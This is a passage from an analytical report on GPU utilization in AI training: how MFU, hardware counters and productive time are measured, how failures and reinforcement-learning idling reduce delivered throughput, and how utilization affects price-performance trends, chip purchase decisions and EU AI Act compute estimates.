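Another error affected models that combine several kinds of layer, because the software treated every layer as a standard one with attention and a dense feed-forward part, although some layers did much less arithmetic. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it reported an MFU of 24.5%, while the counters showed 15.6%. After a correction, later runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs had an MFU of about 18%, within one percentage point of the counters. Excluding the 82 of 608 jobs affected by the two errors raises the correlation between MFU and the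 counters from 0.53 to 0.78.

In a third case, which is less clearly an error, a video-generation model on 256 GB200s had a reported MFU of 26% and a counter reading of 34%. Pedersen and colleagues traced the gap to full recomputation and raised the MFU to 33% by adding the repeated forward pass to the formula. But MFU excludes recomputation by definition, so 26% was the correct MFU, and 33% is the HFU. Operators who use counters to audit MFU can expect a similar gap whenever a job recomputes activations.

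The counters can also reveal slow jobs that report no MFU. A team at NVIDIA that trains models for robots noticed a low reading on a run with 256 H100s and recorded a detailed trace. Someone had left a debugging option on in the shared code. It made the software verify every exchange between GPUs by sending extra messages through the host processors, which left the Tensor Cores idle for most of each step. Turning it off raised utilization 2.5-fold. Researchers rarely calculate FLOP per token for small experiments, so the team might not have noticed the problem without the counters.

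### A higher MFU at the same speed

Utilization can change when speed does not, as happened in a month-long NVIDIA run that trained a mixture-of-experts model on 6,144 GB200s. Training normally combined BF16, FP8 and NVFP4, but the team switched to BF16 alone during several debugging periods. Throughput per GPU stayed roughly constant, while MFU rose because it was calculated against a lower assumed peak.

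The paper shows utilization only relative to the run's average, so a hypothetical example is needed to illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose each GPU sustains 750 TFLOP/s. If half of the operations are in BF16 and half in FP8, the effective peak is 3,333 TFLOP/s and MFU is 22.5%. If all of them are in BF16, the peak is 2,500 TFLOP/s and MFU is 30%. MFU is 7.5 percentage points, or a third, higher in the second case, although training is no faster.

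The hardware counter readings also rose. A BF16 multiplication keeps the Tensor Cores busy for about twice as many cycles as the same multiplication in FP8, so the same work per second produces a higher reading. On average, the counters and MFU agreed to within 1 percentage point in both modes.

Pedersen and colleagues do not explain why BF16 was no slower. Communication and small operations may have taken up most of each step, as they often do in mixture-of-experts models. However, the switch on the GB200s was part of debugging, so other settings may have changed too. This is a reason for operators to track tokens per second alongside utilization, since neither MFU nor the counters would have shown that the lower-precision formats brought no gain.

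### How failures interrupt a run

Synchronous training requires every GPU to finish each step before the next one begins, so a single failure usually stops the whole job. The operator then replaces the faulty machine and restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and training state. The run loses the restart time and all progress since the checkpoint. Saving checkpoints can also pause training.

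Meta logged 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on as many as 16,384 H100s, an average of one every 2.8 hours. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 47 were planned, for work such as firmware updates, and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs and faulty GPU memory were the most common causes. Software bugs caused 54 interruptions, and network switches or cables caused 35.

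Despite this, Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so the losses totaled less than 130 hours, or an average of less than 17 minutes per interruption. Software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work. Throughput also varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the GPUs lowered their clocks in the midday heat. Unlike the time lost to interruptions, this loss belongs in MFU.

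### How productive time depends on cluster size

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) studied failures in two Meta clusters with a total of 24,000 A100s. The data cover 11 months, 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. Hardware failures affected only 0.2% of the jobs in the larger cluster, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of that cluster's GPU time, because a job with more GPUs is more likely to contain one that fails.

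The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, with eight GPUs per server. At that rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours and a job on 131,072 GPUs every 14 minutes. The smaller cluster had 2.3 failures per 1,000 server-days, possibly because its workloads put less strain on the GPUs. Llama 3's H100s had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 server-days, if the run used 16,384 GPUs throughout. The study also gives an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which is inconsistent with the larger cluster's failure rate. At 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, a job that size, on 128 servers, would fail every 29 hours.

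Kokolis and colleagues also derived a formula for productive time. For a long run that doesn't have to wait in a queue, it simplifies to:

Productive time ≈ (1 − F × (u + t/2)) ÷ (1 + w/t)

F is the number of failures per unit of time, u the time a restart takes, t the interval between checkpoints and w the time training pauses to write one. On average, a failure happens halfway between two checkpoints, so the run loses t/2 of progress in addition to the restart time u. More frequent checkpoints reduce the lost progress but add more pauses. The interval that minimizes the total time lost is approximately √(2w/F).

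The table applies the formula to the larger cluster's failure rate, with a five-minute restart time and the best checkpoint interval in each case.

| GPUs | Time between failures | Productive time with 5-minute checkpoint pauses | Productive time with 10-second checkpoint pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 7.2 hours | 85% | 96% |
| 12,000 | 2.5 hours | 74% | 92% |
| 16,384 | 1.8 hours | 70% | 90% |

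Between 4,096 and 16,384 GPUs, productive time falls by 15 percentage points with slow checkpoints and 6 points with fast ones. The formula is only accurate when the time between failures is much longer than the time lost to each one, so it doesn't apply to 131,072 GPUs at this failure rate. At that scale, a five-minute restart alone would take more than a third of the time between failures.

Kokolis and colleagues estimate that real runs on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs lasting at least two days were productive around 90% of the time. They assumed five minutes each for restart and checkpoint times, which Meta couldn't reliably track across the clusters.

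Failures also affect other jobs in a shared cluster. When a large job restarts, the scheduler may stop smaller ones to free up GPUs. One job on 1,024 GPUs restarted 35 times and displaced other jobs 548 times. In the larger cluster, such displacement caused 16% of the work lost to hardware failures. A developer who measures only the large job would miss this loss, even though it reduces the useful work the owner gets from the cluster.

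A few faulty servers can cause many of a cluster's job failures. Meta identified 40 servers that failed repeatedly but passed the usual health checks. Removing such servers reduced the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%.

### ByteDance's fault-tolerance system

ByteDance achieved higher productive time with a system called ByteRobust. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report up to 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Productive time leveled off at 97%, then fell slightly later in the run, when engineers introduced new code for long sequences and the machines began to fail more often.

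The paper also classifies about 55,000 incidents from 778,135 training jobs over three months. GPU software errors (CUDA errors) made up 36% of the incidents. In another 17%, developers deliberately stopped jobs to change the code or data. Meta's definition of productive time is meant to exclude failures in users' own code, so its figures are not fully comparable with ByteDance's.

Finding the fault can take longer than restarting. About 10% of the incidents were hangs, in which a job stops making progress without an error message. Ordinary monitoring detects a hang only when a communication timeout expires after 30 or 60 minutes. In one case, a GPU produced wrong results without reporting an error, and engineers needed more than eight hours of tests to find the GPU. ByteRobust therefore often replaces a whole group of suspect machines without identifying the faulty one. On the 9,600-GPU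 job, it could remove eight machines when only one or two were defective.

ByteDance also keeps tested spare machines ready and updates code without releasing its GPUs. On 16,384 GPUs, resuming after a code change took 65 seconds instead of 768. ByteDance now writes checkpoints to storage while training continues. With Megatron-LM's standard method, training on 16,384 GPUs stopped for 13 seconds at every checkpoint, and saving after every step cut MFU to 43% of normal. With ByteDance's method, training stopped for 0.02 seconds and MFU stayed at 99% of normal. Few developers save after every step, however, and with one checkpoint per 100 steps, the standard method would stop training for only about 1.3% of the time.

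MFU can change a lot during a run. ByteDance's engineers started with simple code and improved it during training, which raised MFU to 1.25 times its initial value for a dense model and 1.58 times for a mixture-of-experts model. If MFU rose steadily in the mixture-of-experts run, its average was 18% below its final value. A developer who publishes only the best late measurement can therefore overstate the utilization of the whole run.

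When training data arrive slowly, each step takes longer and MFU falls, while a storage-system failure stops the job and reduces productive time. ByteDance recorded about 2,300 storage-system errors, 4% of all incidents. Developers prevent most short waits by loading data in advance. Reflection did this for its Beam model, but storage problems still interrupted the run several times.

### From peak to delivered throughput

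The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives every figure needed to calculate delivered throughput. Reflection pretrained the model on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days and had to restart the run 103 times. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step, including 5.5 minutes to detect the failure and assign machines.

After a restart, MFU also took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal level and 50 minutes to reach 95%. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before MFU recovered. These slow periods account for the drop in average MFU from 21% to 18%. They do not count as unproductive time, because training continued.

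Productive time was 77.0% of the 21.9 days. The rest includes restarts, repeated steps and 1.7 days in which Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. Excluding those 1.7 days from the total, productive time was about 83%.

| Measure | Factor | Throughput per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed dense BF16 peak | – | 2,250 TFLOP/s |
| In steady operation | 21% MFU | 473 TFLOP/s |
| Averaged over all executed steps | 18% MFU | 405 TFLOP/s |
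| Averaged over the whole run | 18% MFU × 77.0% productive time | 312 TFLOP/s |

Each GPU therefore delivered about 312 TFLOP/s, or 13.9% of the assumed peak. Using the steady-state MFU of 21% but still adjusting for productive time would give 364 TFLOP/s, 17% too high. Ignoring productive time as well would overstate delivered throughput by about half.

The first result, 312 TFLOP/s per GPU, can be checked against the size of the model and its training data. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes 3.34×10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over 6,144 GPUs and 21.9 days, this comes to 287 TFLOP/s per GPU. That is 8% lower, so the first result may be slightly too high.

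Even this calculation leaves out the spare GPUs. Reflection used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for pretraining and ran less important jobs on the other eight, which it kept as spares. Dividing the run's throughput by all the installed GPUs would give 277 TFLOP/s per GPU, although this doesn't count the work the spares did.

For the last fifth of the training steps, Reflection relaunched the job without changing the hardware. It used better fault detection, new alert thresholds and a different checkpoint frequency, which raised productive time from 73.2% to 92.3%. At the same MFU, this increases delivered throughput by 26%, about as much as raising steady-state MFU from 21% to 26.5%.

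The same calculation for Llama 3 gives at least 365 TFLOP/s per H100, with 41% MFU and 90% productive time. A GB300 in Beam's run delivered less arithmetic per second than an H100 in Meta's, despite having more than twice the peak throughput. The GB300 still processed far more text because Beam needs much less arithmetic per token.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning or its ability to carry out tasks. The model generates many responses, a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes successful responses more likely. The training step's forward and backward passes resemble those in pretraining, but generating the responses uses GPUs much less efficiently.

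A model generates text one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU loads the model's weights from memory, and it can reuse them only across the responses it is generating at the same time. This limits an H100 to at most 43% of its BF16 peak when it generates 128 responses at once, and to less than 3% when it generates eight. Attention lowers these limits further, because each response has its own stored data to load.

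*TAILROLL* (2026) found that generating responses took 50% to 76% of each training step, and that the GPUs doing it were idle for 17% to 57% of that time. Most of the idle time came from a few very long responses, because GPUs that had finished their share had to wait for the last response before training could begin.

*Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports a similar share for generation, 64% to 82% of each step. In a test with a batch of 128 responses and a 16,000-token setting, throughput fell from 13.71 TFLOP/s per GPU early on to 0.11 near the end. For scale, these are 4.4% and 0.04% of an A100's BF16 peak. In the workloads that *BatchGen* (2026) describes, the last eight or fewer responses, each over 40,000 tokens, took 30% to 80% of the generation time. Spreading these responses over the idle GPUs and using FP8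 shortened generation by only 5% to 10%.

*TIDE* (2026) estimates the total GPU time lost to idle and poorly used GPUs by comparing actual GPU-hours with those of an ideal schedule that keeps as many responses as possible on each GPU. For mathematics problems and database queries, the loss is 17% to 40% of the GPU-hours in each step. MFU during generation would be low even with the ideal schedule, so this range measures only what better scheduling could recover.

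Developers can reduce the waiting by giving generation and training separate GPUs that work at the same time. Training then uses responses from a slightly older version of the model, which may affect the model's quality. The training GPUs can also end up waiting if responses arrive too slowly. In tests for *ReFlow* (2026), an existing system of this kind left the training GPUs idle 55.8% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, and 46.5% with a 14-billion-parameter model on 64. The generation GPUs were idle less than 10% of the time. *ReFlow* cut the training GPUs' idle time to about 16% in both tests.

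These papers all present remedies for idle GPUs, so their developers had reason to choose workloads in which GPUs wait a lot. The ranges are better evidence of how severe idling can get than of the industry average.

Reflection's reinforcement learning run for Beam shows how dividing GPUs between training and generating responses affects utilization. The run lasted about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GB300s and produced more than 100 million responses. For every GPU that trained the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 generated responses, so only 16% to 20% of the GPUs did the work that MFU counts. Even if the training GPUs had reached 20% MFU, their useful arithmetic would have been 3% to 4% of the combined peak of all the GPUs.

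Failures also have different effects in such a run. Reflection could usually repair a group of generating GPUs while training continued. Only about 16% of failures affected the training side and forced the whole job to restart. Still, one failure that took down several racks destroyed unfinished work amounting to about 7% of the response groups in a batch.

Multiplying peak throughput, MFU and productive time therefore works for pretraining but not for a whole reinforcement-learning run. The formula doesn't count the work of generating responses, and a GPU can be waiting for them even when no machine has failed. To compare systems for this kind of work, an operator needs to measure completed training steps per GPU-hour on the same task, with the same model and response lengths.

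## What utilization does to price-performance trends

Price-performance is the amount of computing that a dollar buys. Studies of its growth nearly always divide a chip's peak FLOP/s by its price, so they describe what buyers would get at 100% utilization. The resulting price-performance figures are two or more times too high, but the growth rate is wrong only if real utilization changes from year to year.

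### What the trend studies measure

Epoch AI has published several of these trends. Its first study used 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) focused on chips that researchers had used for machine learning. Epoch AI's latest analysis weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only NVIDIA's data-center chips.

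| Study | Chips | Peak measured in | Growth in peak per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first study | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | 33% a year | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, *Trends in machine learning hardware* | 33 machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 | FP32 | 39% a year | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16, dense | 41% a year | 2.0 years |
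| Epoch AI, latest analysis | 24 chips, 2023–2025 | FLOP/s times bits per number | 49% a year | 1.7 years |

The latest growth figure has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a lower rate than any in the table. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the gap between their 41% and Epoch AI's 30% partly to the choice of chips and the treatment of Tensor Cores. They use the Tensor Core peak for any chip that has one, while Epoch AI tracks Tensor Core and non-Tensor Core performance separately.

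None of these trends accounts for utilization, but the more recent studies discuss it. *Trends in machine learning hardware* puts utilization in machine-learning training at 20% to 70% and treats the peak as an upper bound. According to Epoch AI's latest analysis, realized performance per dollar can differ substantially from what the specifications imply. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that NVIDIA calculates its peaks at a boost clock that the chip can hold only for a limited time.

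### Correcting the growth rate

Delivered FLOP/s per dollar is peak FLOP/s per dollar multiplied by MFU. The growth factors therefore multiply as well:

Growth in delivered FLOP/s per dollar = growth in peak FLOP/s per dollar × growth in MFU

A factor of 1.35 means an increase of 35% a year, and a factor of 0.9 means a decrease of 10%. For whole training runs, growth in productive time is another factor to multiply by.

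Suppose peak throughput per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, about midway between the growth estimates of 30% and 41%. Suppose also that MFU falls from 60% to 41% over 2.5 years, roughly the drop measured between the A100 and the H100. That fall multiplies delivered throughput by 0.68 over the period, or 0.86 a year, so delivered throughput per dollar grows 1.35 × 0.86, or 1.16-fold, a year. It doubles every 4.7 years, compared with 2.3 years for peak throughput per dollar. After 2.5 years, a dollar buys 1.45 times as much computing, compared with 2.1 times if MFU had stayed constant.

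**Rising utilization.** If MFU grows 1.1-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's small sample of training runs, delivered throughput per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year (1.35 × 1.1) and doubles every 1.8 years, so the peak trend understates progress. An MFU of 41% could grow by 10% a year for only about seven years before it reached the H100's practical ceiling of about 80%.

Over shorter periods, better software can matter more than new chips. Patel and Nishball calculated the cost of GPT-3 training runs, which NVIDIA's software updates sped up during 2024. They held the price at $1.42 per GPU-hour, so the H100's peak throughput per dollar did not change, but the cost of training in FP8 fell from 72 to 54.2 cents per million tokens. Training on GPT-3's original 300 billion tokens would have cost $218,000 in January and $162,000 in December.

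The correction is largest for programs whose speed depends only on memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year, while peak FP16 throughput per dollar grew 41%. At those rates, such a program's utilization falls by 23% a year, and its delivered throughput per dollar takes about nine years to double. Generating text for a few users at a time is close to this case, while training stays closer to the peak trend.

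At 1.35-fold growth a year, peak throughput per dollar rises about 20-fold in ten years. If MFU halves once during that time, delivered throughput per dollar still rises about 10-fold. The table shows how the effect of a single halving depends on the length of the period.

| Period | Gain in peak per dollar | Delivered gain if MFU halves | Delivered growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
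| 2.5 years | 2.1 | 1.06 | 2% | 30 years |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 2.2 | 18% | 4.3 years |
| 10 years | 20 | 10 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| 20 years | 404 | 202 | 30% | 2.6 years |

The error in the growth rate shrinks over longer periods because utilization can move only within a limited range, while peak throughput per dollar keeps growing. Even going from one end of Epoch AI's 20%–70% range to the other changes utilization by only a factor of 3.5. Over the 15 years of the first study, that would change a doubling time of 2.5 years to 3.5 years if utilization fell, or 1.9 years if it rose. A fall of the same size within a single chip generation could cancel all the growth.

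### Deciding between an H100 and a GB200

Someone choosing between two chips needs only the ratios of their costs and peaks. The new chip breaks even when its advantage in delivered speed equals its extra cost:

Break-even MFU of the new chip, as a share of the old chip's = cost ratio ÷ peak ratio

Patel and Nishball estimated in August 2025 that a GB200's total cost of ownership was about 1.6 times an H100's. Total cost of ownership spreads the purchase price over the hardware's life and adds power, hosting and other running costs. The GB200's BF16 peak is 2.5 times as high (2,500 against 989 TFLOP/s), so it breaks even on cost per FLOP at 63% of the H100's MFU. A developer who gets 54% MFU on H100s, as NVIDIA does in its tuned BF16 runs, needs at least 34% on GB200s to break even, and one who gets 41% needs at least 26%.

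NVIDIA's tests suggest the GB200 comfortably exceeds this threshold. In 8-bit formats, it was 2.2 to 2.8 times as fast as the H100 on four of the five models listed earlier, which works out to 38% to 75% more training per dollar. In the first MLPerf results for Blackwell, it was about 2.1 times as fast as Hopper, which implies about 30% more training per dollar.

Poor reliability can reduce the gain. When Patel and Nishball made their estimate, no developer had completed a large training run on GB200 racks. The copper connections between the GPUs in a rack often failed, and operators lacked good tools for finding the fault. If a GB200 cluster is productive 77% of the time, like Reflection's GB300s over the whole Beam run, and an H100 cluster 90%, like Meta's, the GB200 must be about 1.9 times as fast to break even. That requires an MFU 74% as high as the H100's.

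The ratios are different for renters. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), an article updated in October 2026, lists rental indexes from the data company Silicon Data. The table uses an assumed BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s for both Blackwell chips.

| GPU | Rent per hour, October 10, 2026 | Rent relative to H100 | BF16 peak relative to H100 | Break-even MFU relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
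| H100 | $2.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| H200 | $3.43 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 122% |
| B200 | $5.93 | 2.10 | 2.28 | 92% |
| B300 | $6.71 | 2.38 | 2.28 | 105% |

At these rents, a B200 offers only 8% more peak BF16 throughput per dollar than an H100, and a B300 slightly less. A renter benefits from a B300 only if its larger memory or faster network connection raises MFU, or if the job can use 4-bit numbers. The owner of a GB200 can tolerate a much larger drop in utilization. Rents depend on supply and demand as well as costs, and they rose in 2026.

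The same calculation applies when two suppliers offer the same type of chip. Patel and Nishball report that an older H100 service from Google Cloud had an MFU about 10% below average on models the size of Llama 70B, and 15% to 20% below average on a mixture-of-experts model. They conclude that customers should pay 10% to 20% less for it.

### The switch from A100 to H100

In 2023, the cloud company CoreWeave charged $2.21 per hour for an A100 and $4.76 for an H100, according to the technology site TechPowerUp. The H100 cost 2.15 times as much and had 3.17 times the peak BF16 throughput, so its peak throughput per dollar was 47% higher. If the H100's MFU were only 68% of the A100's, the two chips would achieve the same training throughput per dollar.

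Meta and Carnegie Mellon measured almost exactly that ratio in their controlled test. A customer with the same results would have gotten about 1% more training per dollar instead of 47% more.

The H100 compares worse on purchase price. In Epoch AI's latest data, an H100 offered 27% more peak performance per dollar than an A100 in early 2023, so it needed 79% of the A100's MFU to break even. At the measured MFUs, it would have delivered 13% less performance per dollar of chip price. Including servers, networks and power would improve the H100's result, because their costs rise less than the chip's price.

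Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, also describe the H100's improvement in performance per cost of ownership as poor. They blame its higher price and attribute most of the increase to NVIDIA's profit margins. They consider the A100 the better value for running finished models, but think training benefited more from the H100's higher throughput.

Other early tests were more favorable. The start-up MosaicML found the H100 to be 2.2 to 3.3 times as fast as the A100, depending on the model and number format. At CoreWeave's prices, that range means 2% to 53% more training per dollar. Better software improved the H100's value after customers had bought it. NVIDIA's December 2024 runs had a 2.6-fold lead over ByteDance's best A100-generation result. At the 2023 rental prices, that lead would mean about 21% more training per dollar, although the two companies' tests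 were not closely matched.

### Which costs belong in the price

Trend studies also differ in what they count as the price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart based on Epoch AI's data, includes only the purchase price and omits electricity, cooling and infrastructure. For its comparison of leading GPUs, Epoch AI divides the price of an eight-GPU DGX server by eight, so the price per GPU includes a share of the cost of the server and its internal links.

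The next table compares the H100 and the GB200 under four definitions of cost. The chip prices come from Epoch AI's latest analysis, which gives $26,000 for an H100 in 2025 and implies about $37,000 for a GB200. The other rows use Patel and Nishball's estimates for a large cloud company. The peak ratio is 2.53 in every row.

| What the cost includes | H100, per GPU | GB200, per GPU | Cost ratio | Gain in BF16 peak per dollar | Break-even MFU relative to H100 |
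|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | $26,000 | about $37,000 | 1.44 | 76% | 57% |
| Server or rack | $23,750 | $43,100 | 1.81 | 39% | 72% |
| Server or rack, network and storage | $31,250 | $54,200 | 1.73 | 46% | 69% |
| Total cost of ownership | $1.42 per hour | about $2.27 per hour | 1.6 | 58% | 63% |

The GB200 looks best in the chip-only comparison. Its rack-level price is less favorable, partly because the rack includes the links and switches that connect all 72 GPUs. Including networking outside the rack, storage and operating costs then narrows the relative cost difference between generations, since these costs rise less than the server price.

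These prices are rough. NVIDIA publishes no list prices for the chips, and Epoch AI's price for eight H100s is higher than Patel and Nishball's price for a server that contains them. The price per GPU can also depend heavily on whether it includes the rest of the server. NVIDIA launched the DGX A100 server at $199,000, according to AI Business' *While HGX will do it for the cloud* (2020). That is about $24,900 per GPU, nearly twice the roughly $13,000 that Epoch AI's data imply for an A100 alone in 2023.

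Costs also depend on who owns the chip. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, but it prices NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay, which includes NVIDIA's margin. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e provides 5.9 times the peak performance per dollar of an H100. An outside customer who rents TPUs gets less performance per dollar than this because the rental price includes Google's margin.

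Price-performance grows somewhat more slowly in data on whole systems than in most chip trends. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that AI supercomputers' performance doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore grew about 26% a year, close to Rahman's 30% but well below the 41% for NVIDIA's data-center GPUs. This rate still doesn't account for changes in utilization.

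### How a change of number format inflates the trend

If a study uses BF16 peaks for old chips and FP8 peaks for new ones, the change of format alone doubles the new chips' calculated performance per dollar. CoreWeave's *How the MosaicML Platform Makes Large-Scale Model Training More Accessible* reports that, in MosaicML's comparison, an H100 in FP8 trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times as fast as an A100 in BF16, although its peak is 6.3 times as high.

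At CoreWeave's 2023 prices, the peak throughputs imply 2.9 times as much training per dollar, but the threefold speed-up gave only 1.4 times as much. This matches the saving of about 30% that MosaicML reported through Databricks. FP8 saves money if the model trains equally well, and MosaicML needed no changes to its training settings for a 1.3-billion-parameter model in FP8. But the saving is smaller than the doubled peak implies, because FP8 made the training jobs described earlier only 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast.

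In Epoch AI's 2023 study, a chip's peak throughput was on average about 8 times as high with 16-bit Tensor Cores as in FP32, and 13 times as high in 8-bit integer format as in FP32. If a ten-year series switches from FP32 to 16-bit Tensor Cores partway through, the 8-fold jump raises the series' annual growth from 1.35-fold to 1.66-fold.

NVIDIA's best-known claim, a thousandfold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024, combines several such changes. It is called "Huang's law" after the company's chief executive. Del Sozzo and colleagues trace the figure to a comparison of the P100's 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 with Blackwell's 20,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 4, and sparsity for a factor of 2. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year instead of 139%. These gains are per chip, and the gains per dollar were smaller because NVIDIA's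 prices also rose.

Epoch AI's latest trend avoids most of this problem by multiplying each peak by the number of bits in its number format. An H100 therefore gets the same score in FP8 as in BF16. The GB300 is an exception, since its 4-bit peak is three times its 8-bit peak. Epoch AI says the GB300 has roughly 200 times the P100's performance, which fits the 4-bit peak, whereas the BF16 peak would give about 130 times.

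On a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price is 1, the GB300 scores 2.33 based on its 4-bit peak, and the GB200 scores 1.76. The GB300 would score only about 1.55 based on its BF16 or FP8 peak, because it costs more than the GB200. In NVIDIA's training tests on Llama 3.1 405B, the GB300 outperformed the GB200 by 21% to 24%, which would give it a score of about 1.9. GB300s made up more than half of chip spending in the last quarter of 2025, so using the 4-bit peak raises that quarter's average by about a fifth.

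### Is peak still the best index?

Peak throughput is practical for tracking a long trend because manufacturers publish it for nearly every chip and it doesn't change when software improves. Del Sozzo and colleagues use it because no single benchmark or AI model covers GPUs from 2007 to 2025. It also lets them track arithmetic, memory and other components separately. An index of measured speed would have to specify a model, a software version and a cluster size, and each choice could change the result by more than a year's growth. With a year of software updates like the H100's in 2024, a chip's place in the index would depend on the month it was tested.

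These are good reasons to publish the peak trend, but it is still a biased measure of what buyers receive. The errors depend on the chip's design, so they don't average out between neighboring generations. Peak throughput per dollar overstated the improvement from the A100 to the H100. It is a better guide to the switch from the H100 to Blackwell, because programs reach roughly similar utilization on both, as Patel and Nishball predicted in 2024.

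Peak throughput can also rank chips from different manufacturers in the wrong order, as with AMD's MI300X and the H100. Buyers can't correct this error by waiting for more years of data.

Peak throughput per dollar is the best available index of growth over ten years or more, provided the number format stays the same. The remaining uncertainty about utilization is similar in size to the disagreement among the peak trends. Growth rates of 30% and 41% a year differ by a factor of 1.08, close to the 1.1 that Epoch AI found for utilization. Over one or two chip generations, measured training speed divided by total cost is more reliable, even if the test covers only a few models.

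### Estimates that assume a fixed utilization

Forecasters who apply a peak price-performance trend to future training runs implicitly assume that utilization will stay constant. Epoch AI's first study compares its result with a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who assumed a doubling time of 2.5 years. The two doubling times agree closely, but Cotra's is for "effective" FLOP/s per dollar and Epoch AI's is for peak FLOP/s per dollar, so they describe the same rate of progress only if utilization doesn't change.

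Outsiders make a similar assumption when they estimate a model's training compute from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include such a method for companies subject to the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware-based formula is:

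C = N × L × H × U

Training compute in FLOP is the number of chips multiplied by the training time in seconds, the peak FLOP/s per chip and the average utilization. The European Commission lets companies use the utilization they achieved or expect to achieve, and asks for a compute estimate accurate to within 30%. Its two worked examples assume 50% utilization. If the other inputs are exact, an estimate based on 50% stays within the margin as long as the true utilization is between 35% and 65%. Meta's 41% for Llama 3 falls within that range, but the averages of 17% to 25% that NVIDIA measured across its own jobs do not.

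One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. At 50% of 989 TFLOP/s, the formula gives 6.5×10²³ FLOP. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is enough for about 108 trillion tokens. The largest dataset in the Commission's other examples has 36 trillion tokens. If this model also used 36 trillion, its utilization was about 16% and the estimate is three times too high. Some of the GPU-hours may also have gone to work other than training the model.

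Whether a training run crosses the threshold can depend on the utilization chosen, as with Reflection's Beam model. Its pretraining used 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days, with an assumed BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s.

| Utilization used in the formula | Estimated pretraining compute |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the Commission's examples | 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP |
| 21%, MFU in steady operation | 5.5×10²⁴ FLOP |
| 13.9%, including slow periods and lost time | 3.6×10²⁴ FLOP |
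| No utilization needed: 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP |

Assuming 50% utilization puts pretraining above 10²⁵ FLOP, although the count from parameters and tokens is a third of that. Even the steady-state MFU gives a result 64% above the count, because the 21.9 days include interruptions such as restarts. The formula works when utilization (U) covers the same period as training time (L). These figures cover pretraining only, but later training also counts toward the legal threshold.

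The Commission does not require companies to count recomputation, so MFU fits the formula better than HFU or a hardware counter. Using the "GPU utilization" from a monitoring dashboard could make the estimate several times too high. Under the Commission's rules, all operations count equally, whatever their number format, so a company that trains in FP8 can use either the BF16 or the FP8 peak for H, as long as U is measured against the same peak.

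Assuming too high a utilization overstates the compute a known cluster delivers and understates the cost of a known amount of compute. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s takes 5.6 million GPU-hours at 50% of the BF16 peak and 11.2 million at 25%. At $1.42 per GPU-hour, the run costs $8 million at the higher utilization and $16 million at the lower.
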